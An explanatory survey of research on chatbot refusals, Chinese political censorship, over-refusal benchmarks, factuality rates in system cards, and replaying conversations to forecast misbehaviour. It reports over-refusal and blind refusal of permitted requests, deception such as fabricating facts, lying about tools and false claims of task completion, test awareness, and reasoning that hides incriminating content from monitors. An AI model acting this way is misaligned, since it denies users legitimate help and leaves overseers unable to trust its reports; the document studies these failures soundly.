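Chinese rules require companies to keep AI services from producing certain political content, so researchers can compare models made inside and outside the country. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked each one in 100 separate conversations.

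When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the five foreign models. BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the foreign models' rates ranged from 0% to 2.8%. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than where the model came from. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. If the Chinese models were just weaker in general, the gap would have been similar on those topics, so weakness cannot explain the whole difference.

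Pan and Xu identified refusals by keywords and a 100-character limit. They counted evasive replies separately, as one kind of "completely inaccurate" response. For example, a Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. That category also includes fabrications, such as a reply that the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

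DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, but only 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, so refusals evidently do not count as inaccurate. DeepSeek therefore withheld or misstated the key facts about half the time or more.

Chinese companies also block answers with software outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five public services in March 2025 with 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They ran each of the 240 versions five times and recorded what appeared on the screen and what the server sent. In response to "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, and the website then replaced it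 with a security warning.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once in five runs | Share of all runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 78% | 42% |
| Kimi | 49% | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 37% | 19% |
| Qwen | 26% | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. DeepSeek and Qwen blocked the same share of runs, although DeepSeek looks stricter in the first column. Most of Qwen's blocks came before the model had written anything, and these were almost always the same from run to run. DeepSeek more often stopped an answer partway through, and whether it did so depended on what the model happened to write. The fifth service, Doubao, blocked only 6% of the questions at least once. These figures exclude refusals that the model itself wrote, so a low rate does not mean that the user got an answer.

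DeepSeek's 37% is close to Pan and Xu's 36% only by coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Ablove and colleagues counted questions that the service blocked at least once, while Pan and Xu measured the share of replies that were refusals.

Comparing models by country of origin does not show whether the Chinese models are cautious about politics in general or about China in particular. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by changing only the place in a request. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. When asked to help organise a petition, for instance, Kimi supplied a plan for a Canadian city but not for Chinese ones.

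| Requests in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The US models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though this tendency was much stronger in the Chinese models. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people, compared with 33% of requests to help express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the purpose was to support the government.

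The effect of setting the request in China was about 42 points smaller for requests in Chinese than for those in English, partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help, the effect in Chinese grew but remained smaller than in English. The Chinese-language labels are provisional because nobody had yet settled the disagreements between the two AI reviewers that assigned them. But a count of open refusals would clearly have missed many of the Chinese-language replies that gave no help.

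### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some safe ones that contain similar words. Over-refusal benchmarks measure this with harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes three of these benchmarks. XSTest has 250 prompts, FalseReject has 16,000 and OR-Bench has 80,000. On OR-Bench, the correlation between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate was 0.89 across 32 models, so models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

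*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) combined ten public test sets into 7,664 prompts and gave each prompt once to each of six models. The classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between newer models. The study repeated every refused prompt outside the harmful group four times. Judging by the number of repeats, the models had refused about 11% of all prompts outside that group. These prompts include 1,149 controversial ones as well as the harmless ones, so the over-refusal rate could be much lower.

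Refusals are even rarer when the questions are not chosen to look suspicious. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 responses from each. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini 3 Flash never refused. These figures include only replies that openly declined and gave no substantive information, so a reply with one useless general remark would not count.

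A low average can hide a problem for one group of users. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, and those two languages appear to account for about 14 of its 16 refusals. Even 2% is small, but a test in English alone would have found no refusals.

Kashif and colleagues found a much larger imbalance in the small Llama model. They asked three models how they would feel about everyday dealings, such as renting out a room, with a person who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. The other two models never refused. Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring answers, which would have removed this difference. When the researchers included the refusals, most of their seven bias measures scored them as unbiased, so the North Korean prompts appeared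 to get fairer treatment than when they were excluded. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the bias score.

Another weakness of over-refusal benchmarks is that a model can get a perfect score by never refusing anything. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology research, therefore supplements its main set of 141 prompts with 15 that a model should refuse. These ask for specific instructions for causing harm, with no medical or defensive purpose. A low refusal rate on the main set indicates good judgement only if the model also refuses these 15.

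### Unjust and absurd rules

Ordinary over-refusal benchmarks use harmless requests that almost anyone would agree the model should answer. Pattison and colleagues instead tested requests that involve breaking a rule that may not deserve obedience. In one example, a city makes residents sort recycling into five categories and then sends everything to the same landfill. They call it "blind refusal" when a model declines to help without considering whether the rule is defensible.

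A language model wrote 1,290 cases involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. In most cases, the user had one of four reasons to break the rule:

- The authority had no right to make the rule.
- The rule itself was unjust or pointless.
- The authority applied the rule unfairly.
- The user's circumstances justified an exception.

The remaining cases were controls, where the rule was fair and the model should refuse. Automatic checks removed any case where a moderate, impartial person could plausibly defend the rule, or where the method of breaking it gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Two reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 200 final cases.

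The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families on the cases, and GPT-5.4 classified each response. A response counted as help only if it contained advice the user could act on. Sympathy, general information or a suggestion to see a lawyer counted as deflection, and the researchers combined deflections with refusals in the main result. By that measure, the models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with a defective rule or a justified exception. Two human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on this classification.

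The danger of the information explains part of the result. An automatic check had marked 57% of these cases as requiring knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as knowledge of computer security. In the remaining cases, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

The models helped in 24.6% of the cases with a good reason to break the rule and in 4.2% of the controls, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. Grok 4 was the most helpful model but not the best at telling them apart. It helped in 58.0% of the cases with a good reason and 33.5% of the controls. The GPT-5.4 models helped in only 8% to 11% of the cases with a good reason.

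The judge also found that 57.5% of the responses to these cases considered the reason for breaking the rule. That figure includes responses that helped, so it is the wrong one for the often-quoted claim that models see the problem and decline anyway. Of the responses that declined, 56.5% considered the reason, and these made up about 43% of all the responses. The published figures imply that about 61% of the responses that helped also considered it. Responses that considered the reason were therefore only slightly more likely to help than those that did not.

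Even 43% probably overstates how often a model recognised a good reason and still declined. The judge found this kind of reasoning more often than the human reviewers did, and it also counted responses in which the model considered the user's reason and rejected it. In those responses, the model did assess the rule, though perhaps wrongly.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

For requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, Pattison and colleagues note that developers have moved from outright refusals towards replies that vary with the context. The model gives the safe part of the answer and leaves out the rest. Suppose a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods. A cautious older model might have refused, while a newer one might describe how thieves distract staff and which shelves to watch, but leave out how to remove a security tag. This gives the shopkeeper most of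 what he needs without teaching a thief much.

Partial answers improve on refusals only when the safe part is what the user wanted. Otherwise, the refusal rate falls but the user is no better off. If the developer of the Westbrook chatbot retrained it to replace its four refusals with remarks about the complexity of housing policy, its refusal rate would drop from 4% to zero, but 30 voters in 100 would still not get an answer.

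Training can encourage this substitution. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes a training method in which a judge model checks for direct refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A vague reply would pass this check. The method also uses a second model to reward helpfulness, which should discourage vague replies, but only if that model can recognise them.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between generations of models. GPT-5's refusal rate on social issues was less than a third of GPT-4.1's, but it is unclear from the refusal rates alone whether GPT-5 answered the questions that GPT-4.1 refused or gave partial or vague replies to some of them. A checklist for each question, like the ones Saturn used for financial advice, could distinguish full answers from partial or vague ones.

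Counting every partial answer as a failure would be equally misleading. *Blind Refusal* classes a response as a deflection if the user still cannot do what they asked about, even if it offers a lawful alternative that would solve the problem. A tenant who asks how to get around an unfair rule may be better off with a good complaint letter. The study did not rate the alternatives, so it cannot show how many deflections were useful.

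### When avoiding a question is right

Some researchers think chatbots should avoid election questions altogether. Stanusch and colleagues prefer Gemini's strict blocking of such questions to ChatGPT's almost complete lack of blocking, because a model can state a false rule about voting as confidently as a true one. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a report on the 2025 German federal election, the group had already advised companies to stop their chatbots from answering electoral questions and to send users to official sources. Most questions about how to vote have an official source, and a voter who is given the wrong date may lose the chance to vote.

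Blocking answers to prevent errors also removes correct ones. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics accept that evasion can be good when the model cannot provide reliable information, but they found that Bing Chat often failed to answer simple questions about candidates, which made it less useful as a source. Filters can also be unfair. Copilot's filters protected English speakers from errors but left most Greek speakers exposed to them.

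Whether a model should block election questions depends heavily on how often it answers them correctly. If it is right 60% of the time, blocking them all is better when a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 95%, that threshold rises to 19 times. Advice to block them based on the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 may therefore be too cautious for a more accurate product. It may still be right for questions about where and when to vote, where an error can do serious harm and the official answer is easy to find.

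In some other cases, accuracy figures cannot settle whether a model should answer. When a Chinese model declines to discuss a protest, the law that governs its developer may require the refusal. Researchers can count these refusals, but whether they are failures depends on whether one thinks the law should limit what the model tells users. Whether a chatbot should tell people which party to vote for also depends partly on what role a company's product should have in an election.

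*Blind Refusal* has the same difficulty, although it aims to include only obvious cases. Its list of possible justifications for breaking a rule includes the case of a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work. Most people would want a model to refuse to help him. The automatic checks should have removed cases like this, but they rely on a model's judgment of what a reasonable person would think. A different judgment would produce a different set of cases and probably a different refusal rate.

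Questions about self-harm may be the hardest to label. A nurse, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, and a person thinking of suicide might all ask which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Clinicians could grade the question by risk, but they couldn't tell from its wording who had asked it. A full answer could save the child but endanger the suicidal person. A reply that gives only an emergency number might protect the suicidal person but delay the parent. Whether that reply counts as evasive depends on how much risk to one person justifies withholding information from the others.

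## What developers measure on live traffic

A chatbot's developer is best placed to measure how often ordinary users encounter failures, because outsiders can see few of its conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses to typical ChatGPT prompts contained a major factual error, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, o3. These rates measure false claims, but not how often a response goes beyond a document the user supplied or avoids the question.

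### OpenAI's factuality measure

The measure appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI gave each model prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", but does not explain in the card how it chose them. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for major and minor errors. The rates below come from the card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

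| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made slightly fewer correct claims per response than o3, but the difference is far too small to explain the fall in errors.

The 4.8% figure excludes responses with only minor errors. Based on the chart, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, of which 0.34 were wrong on average. As many as 34% of responses could therefore contain an error, if none contained more than one.

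To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. These results suggest that the people did not judge a random sample. The grader found errors in at most 13% of any model's claims, so in a random sample, errors that only the grader found could account for most of a 25% disagreement rate only if people had disputed almost every error it reported. OpenAI may have tested mainly claims that the grader had marked as wrong. In that case, the 75% agreement rate is weak evidence of how many errors the grader missed among the claims it passed.

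The grader checks claims against the web, so it passes a true claim even if the user's document does not support it. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured "closed-domain" hallucinations, such as a summary that adds information missing from the article, separately from "open-domain" ones. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The GPT-5 figures for ChatGPT prompts combine everything into one rate.

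The mix of prompts also affects the rate. People ask ChatGPT for poems and computer code as well as facts, and a response without factual claims cannot contain a factual error. The card does not give the share of sampled responses that made no factual claims. If it was 40%, the overall rate of 4.8% would mean that 8% of the remaining responses contained a major error.

### Later models and harder prompts

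OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, describes the measure in nearly the same words. It concludes that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better, and gives the overall rates only in charts. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the charts show errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and major errors in 5.8% of its responses. Aigazine gives 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

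If Aigazine read the charts correctly, something other than the model's accuracy changed between August and December. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If responses still contained 7.5 claims on average, as in August, nearly nine in ten wrong claims would have to be major errors, each in a different response. More likely, the December grader divided responses into more claims or treated more errors as major. Rates from different system cards therefore do not form a trend, even for the same model.

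Web search substantially lowers hallucination rates. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying Mashable's reading of the card, gives average rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and reports that browsing lowered GPT-5.2's rate. If these are rates per response, search roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate. ChatGPT can search by default, but many requests through OpenAI's programming interface do not use search, so companies that build products without it can expect more errors than the ChatGPT figures suggest.

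For the December card, OpenAI also used a classifier to pick out prompts on five subjects, including law, finance and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% on each. This is compatible with Saturn's 57% failure rate on financial questions, because OpenAI's rate may be per claim and its grader doesn't count omissions, which made up most of Saturn's failures.

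OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, made the improvement sound larger than the card did. It reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. In Aigazine's figures, the share of responses with major errors fell by a similar proportion, from 8.8% to 5.8%, which is a drop of three percentage points. OpenAI obtained the 30% figure with search on and reasoning at maximum effort, a setting few people use.

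OpenAI moved to harder prompts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), which measures factuality only on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It states that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were correct, since a higher share could not rise by 23% without exceeding 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. Either way, the share of responses containing an error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

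Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI claimed GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's new default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. The claimed reduction on flagged conversations was 37.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, uses one set of prompts representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, one of flagged conversations, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. The card counts a response as failing if it contains any factual error, whereas the 2025 cards required a major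 one.

Hard prompts make OpenAI's published factuality figures more useful for comparing models when errors are rare in ordinary use. But OpenAI warns that the new values "do not reflect production prevalence", so they are a worse guide than the earlier figures to how often users encounter errors.

### Figures from other developers

xAI has also published a rate based on its users' queries. xAI took a stratified sample of information-seeking queries from its production traffic, which means that it divided the queries into groups and sampled each group. The hallucination rate fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1, both without extended reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web*. A stratified sample gives a rate for all such queries only if each group counts in proportion to its share of traffic. The 4.22% looks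 close to GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5% of claims, but the companies used different queries and graders, so it does not show that the models are equally accurate.

VentureBeat also reports that Grok 4.1 scored 2.97%, down from 9.89%, on FActScore, a test set of 500 biography questions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes tests of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card, reports that these include tests for factual hallucinations, "input hallucinations" and resistance to false premises, and that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. Anthropic's definition of honesty also rules out evasive answers, meaning vague or heavily hedged ones given out of "epistemic cowardice". Like Google's FACTS scores, these results compare models under test conditions and don't estimate how often users get false or vague answers.

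### Deception in real conversations

OpenAI has measured some failures in responses that users received. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, it gave the model to some ChatGPT users in a trial and ran automatic monitors over large samples of the conversations. The monitors covered the model's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*) as well as its responses, and classed GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations, misreporting what a tool returned, and sounding more certain than the reasoning justified.

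GPT-5.2 Thinking did much worse than GPT-5.1 on one of OpenAI's test sets, which consisted of questions about charts with the images removed. The model should have said that it could not see an image. When the questions also demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer to 88.8% of them, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser format requirements, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. The rate on live traffic could still fall, because few users ask about a missing image and demand only a number in reply. But a business whose software sends thousands of images and accepts only numbers could see this failure often if some uploads fail.

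### Replaying past conversations

A developer can also estimate a new model's failure rates before anyone uses it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then labels the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it labels real responses in the same way, so the researchers can compare the predicted rates with the actual ones.

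A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional ones are. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests.

The table shows six of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 responses.

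| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

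The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would fall by about half or more. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, and the rate actually rose by a fifth. It also underestimated browser misuse by a factor of 21.

Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which cover only disallowed content such as hate or violence. When the actual rate of such content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the tests on difficult prompts did so in seven. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average.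 It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least half, but a developer cannot know before release which categories those will be.

The largest errors arose mostly because the replay system did not faithfully reproduce the live product and its tools. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. In a typical category, the live rate also varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept changing the product's hidden instructions. A rate measured over only two weeks, like the GPT-5.4 figures in the table, may therefore differ from the model's long-term rate.

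"Fabricating facts" also has a narrow meaning here. A response counts only if the model presents information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not, so unintentional errors are excluded. This explains why GPT-5.2's rate was only 0.27% of responses, while Aigazine puts major factual errors at 5.8%. Treating 0.27% as the model's hallucination rate would understate its errors by a factor of about 20.

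Labels that depend on the model's reasoning could also become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If a later model left its doubts out of its reasoning, its measured rate of fabrication would fall even if it misled users just as often.

Removing personal details from the conversations may cause the opposite error. OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.5 suggested that fabricated facts had become more common, but the company thinks removing identifying details may have produced false positives.

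### Public conversation logs

Outside researchers can also replay conversations from public collections. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by users in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test whether such old conversations are still useful, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of them. Both work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with real-world rates.

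WildChat was a rough guide to those rates. Predictions based on it for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the judge made the predictions only somewhat worse overall, with the largest loss for concealed uncertainty.

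Predictions based on WildChat were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with longer tasks and tools. These include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools, which are the categories most relevant to unsupported answers. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to estimate how often a model produces hateful content, but an estimate of how often it invents facts would be less reliable.

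Researchers can send the same prompts from a public log to several companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. A second OpenAI judge ranked the models almost identically, but both judges could be biased toward OpenAI's models. The test also counted all kinds of misbehaviour together, so its ranking does not show which models give unsupported or evasive answers more often.

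Neither study reports how many requests came with a source that could settle whether the answer was supported. About 67% of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A greeting needs no source, but many of the other short conversations could have included a pasted article or a question that the web could answer. To estimate the share, researchers would have to take a random sample of requests and label whether each one came with a document, could be checked on the web, or had no applicable source, as with a request for a poem.

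### Missing conversations and unmeasured failures

Traffic samples have a more realistic mix of tasks than any written test, but they leave out many users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API requests, and conversations with attached files.

The exclusion of attached files matters most for measuring unsupported claims. When someone uploads a contract and asks about its terms, the contract is the source needed to check the answer. Many people who use ChatGPT with confidential documents are probably also business customers or have opted out of sharing their data. The replay figures therefore cover few of the conversations that most resemble FACTS Grounding or the legal research tests. Pasted text may remain in the sample, but none of the 20 categories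 covers claims that go beyond that text.

The 20 categories cover only some evasive answers. They include needless requests for confirmation and false claims to have answered a question, which made up at most 0.28% of GPT-5.4's responses. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, in which case the model should have said so. The categories leave out refusals to answer harmless questions and vague replies that do not claim to be complete. OpenAI's set of flagged conversations would also reveal few vague replies, because users flagged those conversations for factual errors. If a user closes the window after a useless reply, the developer may see no sign that anything went wrong.

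OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals, but not on a representative sample. The Astra card reports that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. This result comes from legitimate requests, often about sensitive topics. OpenAI ran its safe-completion tests without the filters used in the product. If those filters block harmless questions, as Copilot's and Gemini's election filters did, the tests would miss those refusals.

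Outsiders must also trust the company's selection and grading. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a commentary on that model's release, praises the use of real queries to measure factuality, but its author could not tell whether OpenAI had used more than one level of error checking. Mistakes can remain hidden when the data are private. The plan that Williams and colleagues registered in advance gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, which made their method look better. They found and disclosed the mistake themselves, but nobody without access to the conversations could have recalculated the rate.

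The documents described here don't give the rate of unsupported claims in ordinary requests that come with a document, or the rate of evasive answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI could estimate both from one random sample of chats by having people check each response against any document the user supplied and record whether it answered the question. The sample would still exclude users who had opted out or deleted their chats, but readers could see whether evasive answers had risen as unsupported claims fell.

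## Whether a rate measured on one task predicts another

Most people who choose a model cannot sample its real traffic first, so they have to estimate its failure rate from tests of other tasks. A test result can carry over to a new task in three ways:

- The *level* carries over if a model that fails on 5% of summaries also fails on about 5% of, say, legal questions.
- The *ranking* carries over if the models that fail least on summaries also fail least on legal questions, whatever the rates are.
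- The *direction* of an effect carries over if a change that reduces failures on summaries, such as a new version of the model, also reduces them on legal questions.

A model's rate of evasive or unsupported answers on one task rarely matches its rate on another. The ranking of models by that rate sometimes holds across tasks, mainly when both tasks depend on the same habit or the same knowledge. Evidence is mixed on whether rates on different tasks move in the same direction.

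### Rankings in the FACTS results

The FACTS suite allows a simple check of rankings, because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on its grounding, recall and search tests in December 2025. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For hedging rates on recall and on search, the squared differences in rank add up to 115.5, which gives a correlation of 0.79. For grounding scores and the share of attempted recall questions answered correctly, they add up to 372, which gives 0.34. The other correlations in the table come from the same published results.

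| Measures compared across 15 models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Hedging rate on recall, hedging rate on search | 0.79 |
| Grounding score, share right when attempted on recall | 0.34 |
| Grounding score, share right when attempted on search | 0.34 |
| Share right when attempted on recall, the same on search | −0.03 |
| Hedging rate on recall, grounding score | −0.05 |

A model that often hedges when answering from memory also tends to hedge often when it can search. But how often it hedges from memory does not predict how well it sticks to a document it is given.

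The correlation of −0.03 matters most to people choosing a search assistant, because picking one by its recall errors would have been no better than picking at random. GPT-4.1 ranked sixth for the reliability of its answers from memory and last for its answers with search, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked tenth from memory and first with search. This is probably because answers from memory depend on what the model learned in training, while answers with search depend more on finding the right page and declining to answer when there isn't one.

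These correlations are imprecise. With 15 models, the 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.79 and −0.2 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.34. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when they come from only four developers. All four Claude models hedged more than most on both tests, and without them the hedging correlation falls to 0.59. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the 0.34 to 0.48. Errors by the grounding judges probably weaken the correlations with grounding. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

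### Rankings across other tests

Other studies suggest that some models tend to abstain more in general. In *PhantomBench*, the three models that abstained most often on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more often than other models on real ones. Many other models abstained often on invented concepts and rarely on real ones, so a model with a high abstention rate on unanswerable questions may be recognising that they are unanswerable, or it may abstain often on all questions.

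Accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model answers when it should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports *abstention recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model did abstain. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an average accuracy of 81% and an abstention recall of 46%. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same accuracy, 80%, but an abstention recall of 66%. The relation between accuracy and abstention also varied substantially across the benchmark's datasets.

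Model rankings on two tasks agree more closely when both tasks draw on the same knowledge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compares how accurately models describe people, places and other entities in Chinese with how well they locate hallucinations in Chinese text. The rank correlation was 0.74. The paper suggests that both tasks depend mainly on remembered facts. A model could therefore do well on both and still write summaries that include remembered facts missing from the source.

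Refusal benchmarks agree with each other much less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the 48 that gave usable results. Correlations between refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often near or below zero. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and models that did well on them tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks. A developer could therefore cite a good refusal score for a model that is unusually evasive on ordinary questions.

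Desai and colleagues also examined whether pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal agreed because they tested the same concept or because they used the same scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched to a fixed answer, and free text graded by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement more strongly than a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they divided the formats into only two groups, graded by a language model or not, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Some of the agreement between FACTS recall and FACTS search may therefore arise because both require short answers, which a Gemini model grades against a reference.

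Models can rank differently on two tasks even when the tasks cover similar topics. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared all 253 pairs of 23 cybersecurity tasks, using ten models. The models tended to rank similarly on tasks with similar questions, but the correlation between question similarity and ranking similarity was only 0.52. Some of the clearest ranking reversals were between tasks with similar content but different scoring rules. With only ten models, the rankings are noisy, so the true correlation may be stronger.

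Prediction is easiest when the task stays the same and only the questions change. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new questions and compared models' scores on them with scores on an existing, fixed set of tests. For the 14 models in their main tables, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.88 for hallucination and 0.75 for over-refusal. The rankings were mostly similar, although GPT-4o fell from joint second to ninth on over-refusal.

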